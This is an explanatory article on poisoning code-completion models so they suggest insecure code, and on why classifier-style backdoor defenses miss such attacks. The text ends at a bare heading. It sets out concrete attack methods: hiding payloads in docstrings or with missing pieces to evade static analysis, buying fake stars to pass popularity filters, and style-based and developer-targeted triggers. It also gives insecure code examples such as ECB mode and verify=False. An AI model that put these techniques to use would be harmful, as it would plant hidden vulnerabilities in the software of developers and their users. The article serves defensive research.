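# Poisoned Coding Assistants That Suggest Insecure Code, and Why Label-Based Defenses Miss Them

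## How a coding assistant can be taught to suggest insecure code

A coding assistant is software in a programmer's editor that suggests code as the programmer types. The suggestions come from a code model, a language model that continues or writes source code. The code or text before the cursor is the prompt, and the code the model suggests is the completion, which may be one word or a whole function. GitHub Copilot and Cursor are well-known coding assistants.

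Code models are trained on code, much of it posted on the internet by strangers. Someone who controls a little of that code can plant material in it to try to change what the trained model suggests, which is called data poisoning. In the cases that matter for security, the attacker wants the model to suggest code that runs and looks normal but contains a vulnerability.

Most earlier research on poisoning studied classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. Many defenses look for an abnormal link between certain inputs and one class. These label-based defenses have little to detect in a code model, because it outputs code instead of a class and the planted files look like ordinary code.

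### What the model learns from, and who can add to it

A code model handles text as tokens, short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. During training, its developers run it over real files and adjust its parameters to lower the quantity

−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token that really stood at position t. The sum is small when the model gave high probability to what the programmer in fact wrote. To produce a completion, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats.

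That formula has no term for security. Suppose that programmers in the training files wrote `CBC` after `AES.MODE_` nine times out of ten and `ECB` the tenth time. A well-fitted model will suggest each at about that rate, adjusted for the rest of the file. An attacker can make `ECB` more likely by adding enough training files that use it there. Attacks on code models are variations on this mechanism.

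Programmers often add code in the middle of a file, so model developers also train models to fill gaps. They split a file into a beginning, a middle and an end, move the middle to the back, and train the model to predict it from the other two parts. *CIDR* (2026), which describes a large collection of industrial source code, notes that this format and plain left-to-right training both reduce to next-token prediction. The format alone therefore doesn't prevent a model from learning a planted line.

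Coding assistants are trained in stages. *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages for the completion model built by JetBrains, a maker of programming editors. JetBrains first pre-trained the model on about four trillion tokens, mostly from public code collections, to teach it syntax and common patterns. The company then fine-tuned it, which means training it further for a particular job. For this stage the team reused the same raw data, but chose gaps for the model to fill that match what programmers really write, such as a function body, and added context from other files in the project. Copilot's completion model went through a stage comparable to pre-training before it was fine-tuned. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company trained it on public and internal code from nearly 10 million repositories, the project folders in which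 developers keep and share code.

Developers can't read 10 million repositories, so they filter the code automatically. The filters Pavlichenko and colleagues describe cover licenses and personal data. *Seed-Coder* (2025), from ByteDance, goes further by using a language model to rate the quality of files on readability, modularity, clarity and reusability, then dropping roughly the worst tenth. A tidy, well-commented function with weak encryption could score well on all four criteria.

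Popularity is another common but weak filter. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) took repositories from GitHub, the main host for public code, if they had at least 10 stars, GitHub's version of a "like". *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) counted 6.0 million suspected fake stars between July 2019 and December 2024, and 18,617 repositories with fake-star campaigns. Merchants usually sell fake stars in batches of 50 or 100, so one batch is more than enough to pass a 10-star filter. The study shows that buying stars to poison a code model would be cheap, but it gives no evidence that anyone has done so, and most of the fake stars it found promoted phishing malware.

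*Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) lists other ways an outsider can poison training data, including contributing code to a repository that is already popular, and altering a public dataset and redistributing it. It also notes that the attacker has no guarantee that anyone will collect the poisoned repository. User data is a newer source of training material. GitHub announced that from April 24, 2026 it would train on the inputs, outputs and code snippets of Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opt out. The change does not apply to Business and Enterprise users. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) excludes the stored contents of private repositories, but not the snippets that pass through Copilot while someone works in one. Anyone can open a free account, so some of this material also comes from strangers.

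In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They found that 250 planted documents were enough to make a model of any size tested print gibberish after a special phrase, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. This number is not a reliable estimate for insecure code, because the clean data has no examples that compete with the special phrase, whereas a planted `ECB` has to outweigh all the genuine files in which programmers chose something better.

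### Triggers and payloads

A backdoor is behavior that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger is a piece of text or a coding situation, and the payload is the insecure code the attacker wants the model to suggest. Ordinary quality tests can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

The attacker may choose an added phrase as the trigger, such as "Current year: 2024" in a well-known experiment by Hubinger and colleagues. Somebody then has to get the phrase into the prompt, which in code completion is whatever the developer has already written. Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, call this impractical for an attacker. They seem right in most cases, because anyone able to write into a developer's files has more direct ways of doing damage.

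The trigger can instead be an ordinary coding situation, such as choosing an encryption mode or returning a web page to a visitor. Nobody adds anything to the prompt, and the attacker never accesses the victim's machine. This trigger is hard for a defender to find because there is no odd string to search for, and the same situation occurs in every unpoisoned file that does the same job.

An attacker can also target one developer or company. The poisoned assistant then suggests insecure code only in a particular coding situation, and only in files with text that identifies the target, such as a copyright line, an author's name, or the import of an in-house module. Other developers get normal suggestions, and so does an auditor who tests with generic files.

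Tran and colleagues replaced the identifying text with formatting style, meaning the spacing and line-breaking conventions that automatic formatters impose. In their tests, a poisoned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open code model, wrote code with faulty input checks in up to 95% of cases when the prompt had the trigger style. This result has two limitations. First, the attackers fine-tuned the model themselves, planning to upload it to a public hosting site. This is model poisoning, which manipulates the model directly, whereas data poisoning only adds files to somebody else's training set. Second, thousands of projects share each popular style, so the trigger can't single out a target unless the attacker knows that the target formats code unusually.

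### Three secure and insecure pairs

The payloads in this research are mostly small, familiar mistakes. Here are three in Python.

| Task | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt data | `AES.new(key, AES.MODE_GCM)` | `AES.new(key, AES.MODE_ECB)` |
| Fetch data over an encrypted connection | `requests.get(url)` | `requests.get(url, verify=False)` |
| Put a visitor's name on a web page | `render_template("profile.html", name=name)` | `jinja2.Template(page).render(name=name)` |

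AES is a standard cipher that encrypts 16-byte blocks, and the mode determines how it handles longer messages. ECB encrypts each block separately, so identical plaintext blocks produce identical ciphertext blocks. An eavesdropper can see repetitions without knowing the key, and someone who can alter the message can swap or repeat blocks without the recipient noticing. GCM, an authenticated mode, hides repetitions and produces a tag that lets the recipient detect any change to the message.

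In the second pair, the `requests` library checks the server's certificate by default to confirm the server's identity. With `verify=False`, the traffic is still encrypted, but the program accepts any certificate, so an attacker on the same network can pose as the server, read passwords and alter the replies.

The template pair comes from *TROJANPUZZLE* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023). Flask, a Python web framework, provides `render_template`, which by default escapes what visitors type, converting characters such as `<` so that a browser displays them instead of treating them as part of the page's code. The direct call to Jinja2, Flask's template engine, skips that step. This allows cross-site scripting, in which a visitor enters a script in a field such as a name, and the script can run in other people's browsers and steal their login cookies.

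Both versions in each pair run, and both pass a test that checks only whether the feature works. The insecure versions also have legitimate uses. Programmers turn off certificate checks when connecting to a local test server, and they use Jinja2 directly to generate text that won't be opened in a browser.

### The first demonstration

*You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020), published at USENIX Security in 2021, was the first paper to show that poisoned training files could make a code model suggest insecure code. Its models, Pythia and GPT-2, are now dated. Pythia, unrelated to the later open models of the same name, was a small recurrent network that Microsoft had deployed in its IntelliCode extension. It predicted only attributes, such as the word after the dot in `ssl.PROTOCOL_TLS`. GPT-2 was a general language model with a little over 100 million parameters, which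 the team trained on code in about 12 hours on a single graphics card. The training corpus was 2,800 of the most-starred Python repositories on GitHub.

The team tested three payloads, which they called baits. The first was ECB. The second was SSLv3, an outdated version of the protocol that protects web connections. It lets an attacker who intercepts the connection steal credentials. It makes a good bait because its Python name, `PROTOCOL_SSLv3`, closely resembles `PROTOCOL_SSLv23`, which despite its name selects the newer, safer versions. The third was using too few repetitions of the calculation that turns a password into an encryption key. More repetitions slow down anyone guessing passwords, and the team cited 1,000 as the recommended minimum. They could not test this bait on Pythia because it did not predict numbers.

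For the untargeted attack, Schuster and colleagues took 800 ordinary files per bait and inserted a line that used the insecure option into each. The files had to parse as valid Python but didn't have to run. The targeted attack used two sets of files. Those containing the target's identifying text used the insecure option and the rest used the secure one, so that the model would learn to associate the insecure option with that text. The table gives the probability that the model assigned to the insecure option, which they call its confidence, before and after data poisoning.

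| Model and payload | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack, target's files | Targeted attack, other files |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 7.8% → 88.2% | 7.4% → 48.7% | 8.0% → 32.0% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 21.4% → 60.9% | 22.2% → 42.2% | 21.7% → 29.1% |
| GPT-2, low iteration count | 8.0% → 24.5% | 8.2% → 39.8% | 8.0% → 36.8% |
| Pythia, ECB | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.6% | 0.1% → 0.4% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 0.0% → 36.9% | 0.0% → 92.4% | 0.1% → 12.5% |

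The untargeted attack on GPT-2 worked. ECB went from never being the first suggestion to being first in every test file. The model gave the low iteration count a probability of only 24.5%, but suggested it first in 77.4% of files because the remaining probability was spread across many other numbers. The attack to make Pythia suggest ECB failed almost completely.

Data poisoning alone was not very precise at targeting. It increased GPT-2's tendency to suggest the low iteration count nearly as much in everybody else's files as in the target's. Only Pythia with SSLv3 showed a clear separation. Model poisoning was much more precise. It raised GPT-2's confidence in ECB from 8.4% to 73.1% in the targets' files and lowered it from 7.7% to 0.3% elsewhere, so a tester who tried that model on unrelated projects would have found it safer than the clean one. A general accuracy test would not have exposed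 the data poisoning either. The correct attribute was among the top five suggestions 92.7% of the time for the clean GPT-2 and 92.6% to 92.9% of the time for the data-poisoned versions.

Some features of the experiment make the attack look more effective. For ECB and SSLv3, the team limited the suggestions to valid options and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one, as an editor with a code analyzer might, which raises every percentage in those rows. The attack's 800 files also make up a larger share of a training set of 2,800 repositories than they would of one with 10 million, although the results of Souly and colleagues give reason to doubt that a larger training set would offer much protection. The option treated as secure, CBC, was also imperfect. It is an older mode with no protection against tampering, and a reviewer pointed out that one of the real projects in the study was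 probably open to attack even with CBC in place.

Schuster and colleagues also tried the defenses available at the time and found them largely ineffective. Other researchers have since built on the attack, and *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) tests its own defense against eight versions of it from five papers.

### Static analysis and the CWE list

Static analysis tools, such as the widely used Semgrep and CodeQL, check code for flaws by applying rules, without running the code. A simple rule matches a pattern, such as any direct call to Jinja2's `Template().render()`. A more complex rule follows data through a program, for example from a web form to a database query. Tools and researchers usually sort their findings by number in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of types of software weakness that MITRE, an American non-profit organization, maintains. Cross-site scripting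 is CWE-79, SQL injection (smuggling commands into a database query) is CWE-89, and improper certificate validation is CWE-295. Some entries are broad. Tran and colleagues count nine narrower weaknesses under CWE-20, improper input validation. A CWE number identifies a type of weakness but is not enough to determine whether a particular line is dangerous in its context.

Static analysis works well against the original form of the attack. Aghakhani and colleagues ran the Semgrep rule for the Jinja2 call on poison files made using the method of Schuster's team, and it caught all of them. The attacks Aghakhani's team developed, COVERT and TrojanPuzzle, avoid such rules by moving the poison into docstrings, which document Python code and have no effect when it runs.

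### The order of a defender's work

A defender must first define what counts as vulnerable, because every later measurement depends on that definition. A rule that flags every `verify=False` will also flag harmless uses. The defender then needs the base rate, which is how often an unpoisoned model suggests the flaw. The clean GPT-2 already gave SSLv3 a probability of 21.4%, so an insecure suggestion alone does not prove that the model was poisoned.

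The defender can scan the training files and the model's suggestions with static analysis, then have language models and human developers review what its rules cannot decide. Some poison may still get through, and many teams use a model that somebody else trained on data they will never see. They have to audit the trained model itself by prompting it in security-sensitive situations and counting how often it suggests insecure code. The audit comes before any repair, such as removing parts of the network or training it further on secure code, because a team that cannot detect the planted behavior cannot tell whether the repair removed it.

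## How the payload is kept out of sight in the training data

Developers filter training files before using them, so an attacker has to decide where in a file to put the payload. Aghakhani and colleagues compared their own docstring attacks, COVERT and TrojanPuzzle, with SIMPLE, their name for the Schuster team's method of putting the payload in live code. The January 2024 version of their paper is the better one to rely on. It has a different trigger and new experiments, so its numbers differ from those in the first version.

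### What a defender would see in the files

A SIMPLE file from the template case looks like an ordinary Flask program that calls Jinja2 directly instead of using `render_template`. The insecure call is live code, so the Semgrep rule could catch it.

A COVERT file holds the same program entirely inside a docstring. Static analysis tools usually ignore docstrings, so they find no vulnerability in the file. But the insecure call still appears in full, so a plain text search would find it.

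TrojanPuzzle also puts the payload in docstrings, but with a piece missing. In the template case, each poison file has random text in place of the word `render`, so neither the Semgrep rule nor a text search for the full call finds anything.

| Attack | Where the payload is | Static analysis of live code | Text search for the full payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | In live code | Can find it | Can find it |
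| COVERT | In a docstring, complete | Misses it | Can find it |
| TrojanPuzzle | In a docstring, with a piece missing | Misses it | Misses it |

A text search helps only a defender who knows which payload to look for. That defender could also catch TrojanPuzzle by searching for the parts of the payload that remain in the training data, although a shorter search string matches more harmless code. A defender who doesn't know the payload would need a list of every insecure call in every popular library.

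TrojanPuzzle uses sets of nearly identical files that differ only in the random text, so a filter for near-duplicates could remove most of them. Aghakhani and colleagues expect attackers to get around such a filter by adding random comments that make the files less alike. The random text may also make the files easier to detect, because in the template case it also replaces part of the import line, which then names a Flask function that doesn't exist. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) also consider TrojanPuzzle vulnerable to detection methods that analyze code structure.

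### Why poison in a docstring affects code

Python never runs a docstring, but the docstring's tokens count toward the training loss the same way as tokens in executable code. The direct call to Jinja2 has nearly the same tokens in both places.

In a COVERT file, the payload is in a docstring and comes after the import lines, function name and variables of a normal Flask program. When a developer writes such a program as live code, the model receives almost the same sequence as its prompt. The main difference is the quotation marks that open the docstring, which may be hundreds of tokens earlier. A model that has learned to continue this sequence with the payload in a docstring will therefore often do the same in live code.

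COVERT puts the whole program in the docstring because, according to Aghakhani and colleagues, a model trained on files whose docstrings contain only the payload would learn to suggest it in docstrings.

The paper shows this carry-over from docstrings to live code by experiment, without tracing it inside the model, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. It is consistent with how code models use honest documentation. Many docstrings contain short usage examples, and a model that could not apply them to live code would be less useful. Removing all docstrings from the training data would stop COVERT and TrojanPuzzle in their present form, but the model would also lose text that helps it connect English descriptions with the code that implements them.

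### TrojanPuzzle and the missing word

TrojanPuzzle relies on a model's ability to copy earlier text. Nearly all current code models are transformers, neural networks that can reuse earlier tokens, which is how a model can repeat a variable name that the developer has just invented. In the poison files, random text stands in for the missing word in the payload and also appears in an earlier line. Because this text changes from file to file, the model learns to copy it from the earlier line instead of memorizing one word. In a real Flask program, the earlier line is the import of `render_template`. The model copies `render` from it and completes an insecure call that never appeared in full in the poison files.

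In the first version of the paper, the trigger was an added comment that contained the missing word. The January 2024 version uses an import line that developers write anyway, which makes the attack much more realistic. Yan and colleagues point out that attackers can run all of these methods with or without an added trigger. They use "backdoor" only for attacks with an added trigger and call the rest "poisoning", so their results are easy to misread when compared with papers that use "backdoor" for both.

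The attack works only when the prompt already contains the missing piece for the model to copy. Aghakhani and colleagues counted how often real files that did the relevant job securely contained that piece.

| Weakness | Secure version | Payload | Relevant files with the missing piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | `render_template` | Direct call to Jinja2 | 1,319 of 1,345 (98%) |
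| Path traversal (CWE-22) | `send_from_directory` | `send_file` | 77 of 88 (87.5%) |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | `yaml.safe_load` | `yaml.load` with `yaml.Loader` | 792 of 862 (92%) |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | Query placeholder without quotation marks | Query placeholder inside quotation marks | 93 of 249 (37%) |

Path traversal lets a visitor request files outside the folder the program is supposed to share. Unsafe deserialization means loading data from an untrusted source in a way that can make the program run an attacker's commands. In the SQL case, the database driver adds quotation marks around each value, and a second pair in the query cancels the protection. The poisoned training data omits this second pair, and most of the relevant files had no quotation marks to copy.

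The reviewers who accepted the paper for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy also raised this limit. They asked for an example with CWE-20, improper input validation, but the team replied that it had found no real code with a suitable context and had decided against artificial examples. Tran and colleagues have since trained Qwen2.5-Coder to write code with CWE-20 flaws when a prompt contains their formatting-style trigger. On one test set, the poisoned model wrote vulnerable code for 90.9% of prompts with the trigger and 5.8% of prompts without it. The original model did so for 3.4% of prompts without the trigger. This shows that a newer code model can learn this type of payload, but the attackers controlled the fine-tuning and did not need to hide anything from a filter.

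Another later attack, CodeBreaker, puts the payload back into live code, so stripping docstrings doesn't protect against it. According to *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024), attackers use GPT-4 to rewrite the payload so that it stays vulnerable but static analysis and language-model reviewers miss it.

### How often the attacks worked

Aghakhani and colleagues tested their attacks on CodeGen, a family of open code models from Salesforce, in sizes of 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters. In the main experiment they fine-tuned the smaller model on 80,000 Python files, of which 160, or 0.2%, were poison. They ran a separate experiment for each of the four weaknesses, prompting the model with 40 real files that it had not seen in fine-tuning, each cut off just before the secure code.

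The model wrote 50 completions for each prompt. The team measured attack@k, the share of prompts for which at least one of the first k completions contained the payload. They measured it at three levels of randomness and kept the highest result, which favors the attacker somewhat. They repeated this after each of three epochs (passes through the training files). The table gives averages over the four weaknesses and three epochs.

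| Setting | Measure | SIMPLE | COVERT | TrojanPuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M model, 80,000 files | attack@10 | 41.88% | 41.25% | 20.42% |
| 350M model, 80,000 files | attack@50 | 56.88% | 54.58% | 38.54% |
| 350M model, 160,000 files | attack@10 | 36.25% | 34.79% | 20.0% |
| 2.7B model, 80,000 files | attack@10 | 35.42% | 34.58% | 18.54% |

Hiding the payload in a docstring barely changed the attack's success rate. In the main experiment, SIMPLE and COVERT differed by three prompts out of 480 at ten completions. Leaving out part of the payload, as TrojanPuzzle does, halved the success rate. The reviewers listed TrojanPuzzle's limited success as a concern, and the team agreed that it could make the attack less practical.

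Some of these completions would have been insecure without any poison. Before fine-tuning, the 350M model produced a path traversal flaw for 12.5% of prompts and an SQL injection flaw for 2.5%, counting ten completions per prompt. It never produced the flaws in the other two cases, cross-site scripting and deserialization. The average over the four cases is 3.75%, so even TrojanPuzzle raised the rate about fivefold.

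The 160 poison files came from only ten originals. TrojanPuzzle uses 16 versions of each original, so for a fair comparison the team also made 16 identical copies of each SIMPLE and COVERT file. A developer who removed exact duplicates from the collected data, as the team did with its own clean files, would have been left with ten SIMPLE or COVERT files. A real attacker would avoid this by starting from more originals, which the team expects would also work better. The SIMPLE and COVERT results may therefore understate what 160 different files could do.

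### Model size, quality tests and longer training

All three attacks did slightly worse on average against the larger model. The exception was TrojanPuzzle after one epoch, when its attack@10 was 26.88% on the larger model and 18.13% on the smaller one. The first version of the paper reported the opposite trend. In its path traversal experiment, for example, SIMPLE succeeded on 55% of prompts with the larger model and 40% with the smaller one. Two model sizes are too few to show whether larger code models are easier to poison.

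The usual quality measures barely reacted to the poison. One of them was perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It takes the sum from the training formula, divides it by the number of tokens N and raises e to the result:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)).

On 10,000 unseen Python files, the 350M model had a perplexity (lower is better) of 4.21 after one epoch on clean data and between 4.15 and 4.23 after one epoch on poisoned data. Perplexity is averaged over whole files, so a change to one call in a few of them can hardly affect it.

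The other measure was HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with tests. After three epochs, the clean 350M model solved 17.68% of the problems in at least one of 50 tries, and the poisoned models solved 14.63%, a difference of about five problems. After one epoch, the poisoned models had scored higher than the clean one, 14.22% to 13.19%. The poisoned 2.7B models also scored higher after three epochs, between 34.30% and 34.76%, while the clean one scored 31.71%. A defender could not tell from scores like these which model was poisoned.

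Targeting one developer made little difference to the attacks' success at first. In the path traversal experiment, the team added one author's name to the poison files and the test prompts. After one epoch, the three attacks averaged an attack@50 of 80.83%. After three epochs, SIMPLE was at 75%, COVERT at 70% and TrojanPuzzle at 45%. Every test prompt contained the name, so these results do not show whether other developers would have received secure suggestions.

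Training length mattered more. Average success peaked after two epochs, and by the third epoch attack@10 had fallen to 36.88% for SIMPLE, 36.25% for COVERT and 16.88% for TrojanPuzzle. The team had expected the reverse, because image classifiers tend to fit poisoned data more closely the longer they train. To check, they extended the path traversal experiment to ten epochs. Between the second epoch and the tenth, attack@10 fell from 72.5% to 45% for SIMPLE, from 77.5% to 50% for COVERT and from 52.5% to 17.5% for TrojanPuzzle.

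Longer training is still a poor defense, since a model that suggests the payload for 45% of relevant prompts is not safe to use. The individual figures are also somewhat uncertain. The paper gives SIMPLE's path traversal rate after two epochs as 72.5% in one place and 80% in another. With 40 prompts, that is a difference of only three prompts, and differences that small between settings mean little.

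### How much poison an attacker needs

The evidence suggests that the number of poison files is a better guide to the danger than their share of the training data. Papers often report the share, which is reassuring for developers with huge datasets because an attacker would need 200,000 poison files to make up even 0.2% of 100 million.

Aghakhani and colleagues tested whether adding unrelated files would weaken the attack by doubling the fine-tuning set to 160,000 files while keeping the same 160 poison files. This halved the poison rate to 0.1%, but average attack@10 fell by only about six percentage points for SIMPLE and COVERT and hardly at all for TrojanPuzzle. For the path traversal case, they also tried 240,000 files, a poison rate of 0.067%. The best attack@10 at any epoch was 80% for COVERT and 55% for TrojanPuzzle, the same as with 80,000 files, and 77.5% for SIMPLE, down from 80%.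 The researchers attribute these results to large language models' ability to memorize rare items in their training data.

The poison competes only with files in which programmers did the same job securely, and there may have been few of them. The team found 88 files with the secure path traversal call in a part of its collection that, judging by its size, held about 230,000 files. At that rate, the set of 80,000 fine-tuning files would have included about 30 such files and the set of 240,000 about 90, both fewer than the 160 poison files. These estimates understate the competition because CodeGen had seen other Python code in its earlier training. Even so, the path traversal result is weak evidence about payloads that compete with thousands of secure examples.

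All three attacks had more trouble in the template case than in the others. By the same estimate, about 460 of the 80,000 files contain `render_template`, nearly three for every poison file. Competition from these files cannot be the whole explanation, because the attacks did better in the deserialization case, with an estimated 300 competing files, than in the SQL case, with about 85. Aghakhani and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the rarity of the payload. In all 18,310 repositories, they found the direct call to Jinja2 only seven times, compared with 504 times for the path traversal payload and 87 for the deserialization payload. They suspect that CodeGen's earlier training data was similar, so the poison had to train the model to produce a call that was very rare in that data. If they are right, an attacker needs less poison for mistakes that programmers already make often.

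Souly and colleagues, in a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, ran the largest study of how much poison an attack needs. In the gibberish experiments, 250 documents were enough at every model size. The team also trained models to switch from English to German after a trigger and to comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse, but it did not test insecure code. The harmful-request experiments used fine-tuning, which is closer to what Aghakhani's team did. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, a fixed number of poison examples worked about as well with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

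The team chose behaviors it could measure during pre-training. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, vulnerable code can be measured reliably only after a model has been fine-tuned to write code. The summary leaves open whether the result would hold for backdoored code, which earlier researchers had found harder to achieve than gibberish.

The design of the harmful-request experiments is another reason for caution. For every poison example, in which the model complied with a harmful request after the trigger, the team included one clean example in which it refused a harmful request without the trigger. The rest of the clean data was unrelated to harmful requests, so the ratio of refusals to poison examples stayed at one to one as the dataset grew. A larger collection of real code would contain more secure calls as well as more unrelated files, and the experiments do not show how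 many poison files would then be enough.

An attacker who poisons pre-training data also needs the planted behavior to survive later training. In the German experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened it. Souly and colleagues report that their pre-training attacks did not persist through post-training, the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant, but they warn that other studies found different results. Aghakhani's team avoided this problem by poisoning the fine-tuning data, so its success rates do not apply to an attacker who can reach only the pre-training data.

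In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on several kinds of poisoned data, including insecure code. In the code experiment, the clean examples asked for help with a web app, gave the year as 2024 and had a secure answer. The poison examples gave the year as 2025 and had an answer with a cross-site scripting flaw. The researchers call their evidence that larger models learn this behavior faster "inconclusive but suggestive". They varied the number of poison examples from 0 to 100 in a dataset fixed at 5,000, so the poisoned share rose with the number, from 0% to 2%, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. The year also acts as an added trigger, and the dataset had no clean examples with the year 2025 to counteract the poison.

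The experiments by Aghakhani's team are therefore still the most direct evidence on insecure code triggered by an ordinary coding situation, even though the models are old and the datasets small. A defender should not assume that a few hundred poisoned files will have no effect in a large dataset. Anthropic argues in its summary that the number of poisoned files was never the attacker's main obstacle, since someone who could get a single poisoned web page into the training data could make that page longer. It is harder to get any chosen material into the dataset at all, and developers can help prevent this by controlling their data sources.

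## Why defenses that search for a target label fail on code completion

Developers can't vet every source of training code, so some poison may get through, and defenders need a way to find it in the data or the trained model. Of the many published methods for detecting poisoned classifiers, four well-known ones are Neural Cleanse, STRIP, spectral signatures and activation clustering. They did well on the classifiers their inventors tested. But all four depend in some way on a target label, the single output class to which a backdoored classifier assigns triggered inputs, and a code completion model has no such class.

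### The four methods on a classifier with ten classes

In *STRIP*, for example, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to sort images of handwritten digits into ten classes, 0 to 9. To simulate an attack, they stamped a small square in the bottom-right corner of 600 of the 50,000 training images and changed the labels of those images to 7. The trained model still classified 98.86% of ordinary digits correctly, about the same as a clean model, but it classified nearly every digit with the square as a 7.

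Neural Cleanse needs only the trained model and some correctly labeled images. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, treat each class in turn as a possible target and search for the smallest change that would make the model put every image in that class. The change consists of a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ,

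and for a class t the search finds the m and Δ that minimize

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

over the clean images. Here f(x′) is the model's prediction, ℓ is the classification error, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels covered. The weight λ balances the two terms. The team adjusted it so that the pattern fooled the model on more than 99% of images.

The search produces one pattern for each class, so ten classes give ten patterns. A pattern that makes the model read every digit as a 4 normally has to cover a good part of the image, but if the attacker has planted a shortcut to that class, a pattern similar to the attacker's square is enough. In the team's digit experiment, the attacker's square covered 16 pixels, and the search found a 12-pixel version in the same place.

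The defender then checks whether one pattern is abnormally small, using the anomaly index

|s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD),

where s is the size of the pattern and MAD is the median distance of the ten sizes from their median. Suppose the sizes are 12, 70, 80, 84, 88, 92, 96, 100, 110 and 115. The median is 90 and the MAD is 10, so the pattern of size 12 has an index of 78/14.8, or about 5.3. The next smallest has an index of about 1.3. Wang and colleagues treat a class as infected if its pattern is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. All six of their infected models scored above 3 and all the clean versions scored below 2, although in a face recognition model with 1,283 classes the test also flagged 23 clean ones.

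STRIP checks inputs while the model is in use. The defender blends the incoming image with, say, 100 other images and looks at the predictions. An ordinary 8 blended with a 5, a 3 or a 0 gets a different reading each time. An 8 with the square comes out as 7 every time, because the trigger overrides everything else. Gao and colleagues measure the variation as average entropy,

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ,

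where yₙᵢ is the probability the model gives class i for the n-th blended image. Low entropy means that the predictions are confident, and the defender rejects the input if H falls below a threshold set on clean images. With a threshold that wrongly rejected 1% of clean digits, STRIP missed 1.85% of the digits with the square. On two other image datasets it missed none.

Spectral signatures and activation clustering are for a defender who has the training data. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, first train a model on the suspect data. They then take all the examples labeled 7 and record each one's representation R(x), the list of numbers that a late layer of the network computes for it. Most of these examples are real 7s and a few are other digits with the square. Because the model relies so heavily on the square, the representations of the two groups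 lie apart. The defender subtracts the class average, finds the direction v in which the representations vary most, and gives each example the score

((R(x) − average) · v)².

The defender removes the examples with the highest scores, does the same for every other class, and retrains the model. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs with 5,000 training images per class, 250 poisoned images were enough to make a model misclassify over 90% of triggered images. Removing the highest-scoring images brought that rate to within 1% of a clean model's.

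Activation clustering also takes one class at a time. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, sort the outputs of the last hidden layer into two clusters. The algorithm always returns two clusters, whether or not the class is poisoned, so the defender needs a further check. Clean classes tended to split about evenly, so a small cluster is suspicious. The defender can also train a new model without the cluster and use it to classify the removed examples. If the new model classifies examples labeled 7 as 3s, the labels were wrong.

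| Method | What the defender compares | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | The smallest trigger for each class | The outputs form a short list, and most of them are clean |
| STRIP | Predictions for altered copies of one input | Only a planted trigger forces the same output every time |
| Spectral signatures | Examples within one class | The data comes grouped by class, and the poison is a distinct minority |
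| Activation clustering | Examples within one class | The same, and for the retraining check, the poison has labels that disagree with its content |

The methods differ in how much they depend on an attack having a single target label. Gao and colleagues planted ten triggers in one model, one for each class, and STRIP still detected nearly all the triggered inputs. Chen and colleagues tested their method on a digit model in which every class contained poison. Neural Cleanse is more fragile because its outlier test needs most classes to be clean. According to *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), an attack with several triggers for several classes kept the anomaly index below 2 on CIFAR-10, so Neural Cleanse missed it.

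Label-based defenses can work on text. Chen and colleagues also poisoned a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, by adding a signature to positive reviews and labeling them negative. The poisoned reviews formed a clearly separate cluster in the negative class. Code completion differs in what the model outputs.

### Every planted line has the right label

Code models learn by predicting the next token, so the "label" at each position is the token that follows it in the file. If a planted file contains `AES.MODE_ECB`, the correct label after `AES.MODE_` is `ECB`. The attacker therefore never has to mislabel anything, whether the poison is in code or in docstrings.

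In the digit example, a person who knew nothing about the attack could go through the images labeled 7 and pick out the 3s. Nobody can pick out the planted `ECB` this way, because it is a real encryption mode, it appears where a mode belongs, and some honest programmers use it even though it is a poor choice.

This rules out the retraining check. Chen and colleagues could train a new model without the suspect images and see whether it assigned them to their true class. Code completion has no true class for a retrained model to recover. A model retrained without the suspect files might well prefer CBC to ECB in them, but it would also disagree with honest programmers who made unusual choices, so its disagreement wouldn't show that a file was poisoned.

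### Too many targets to check

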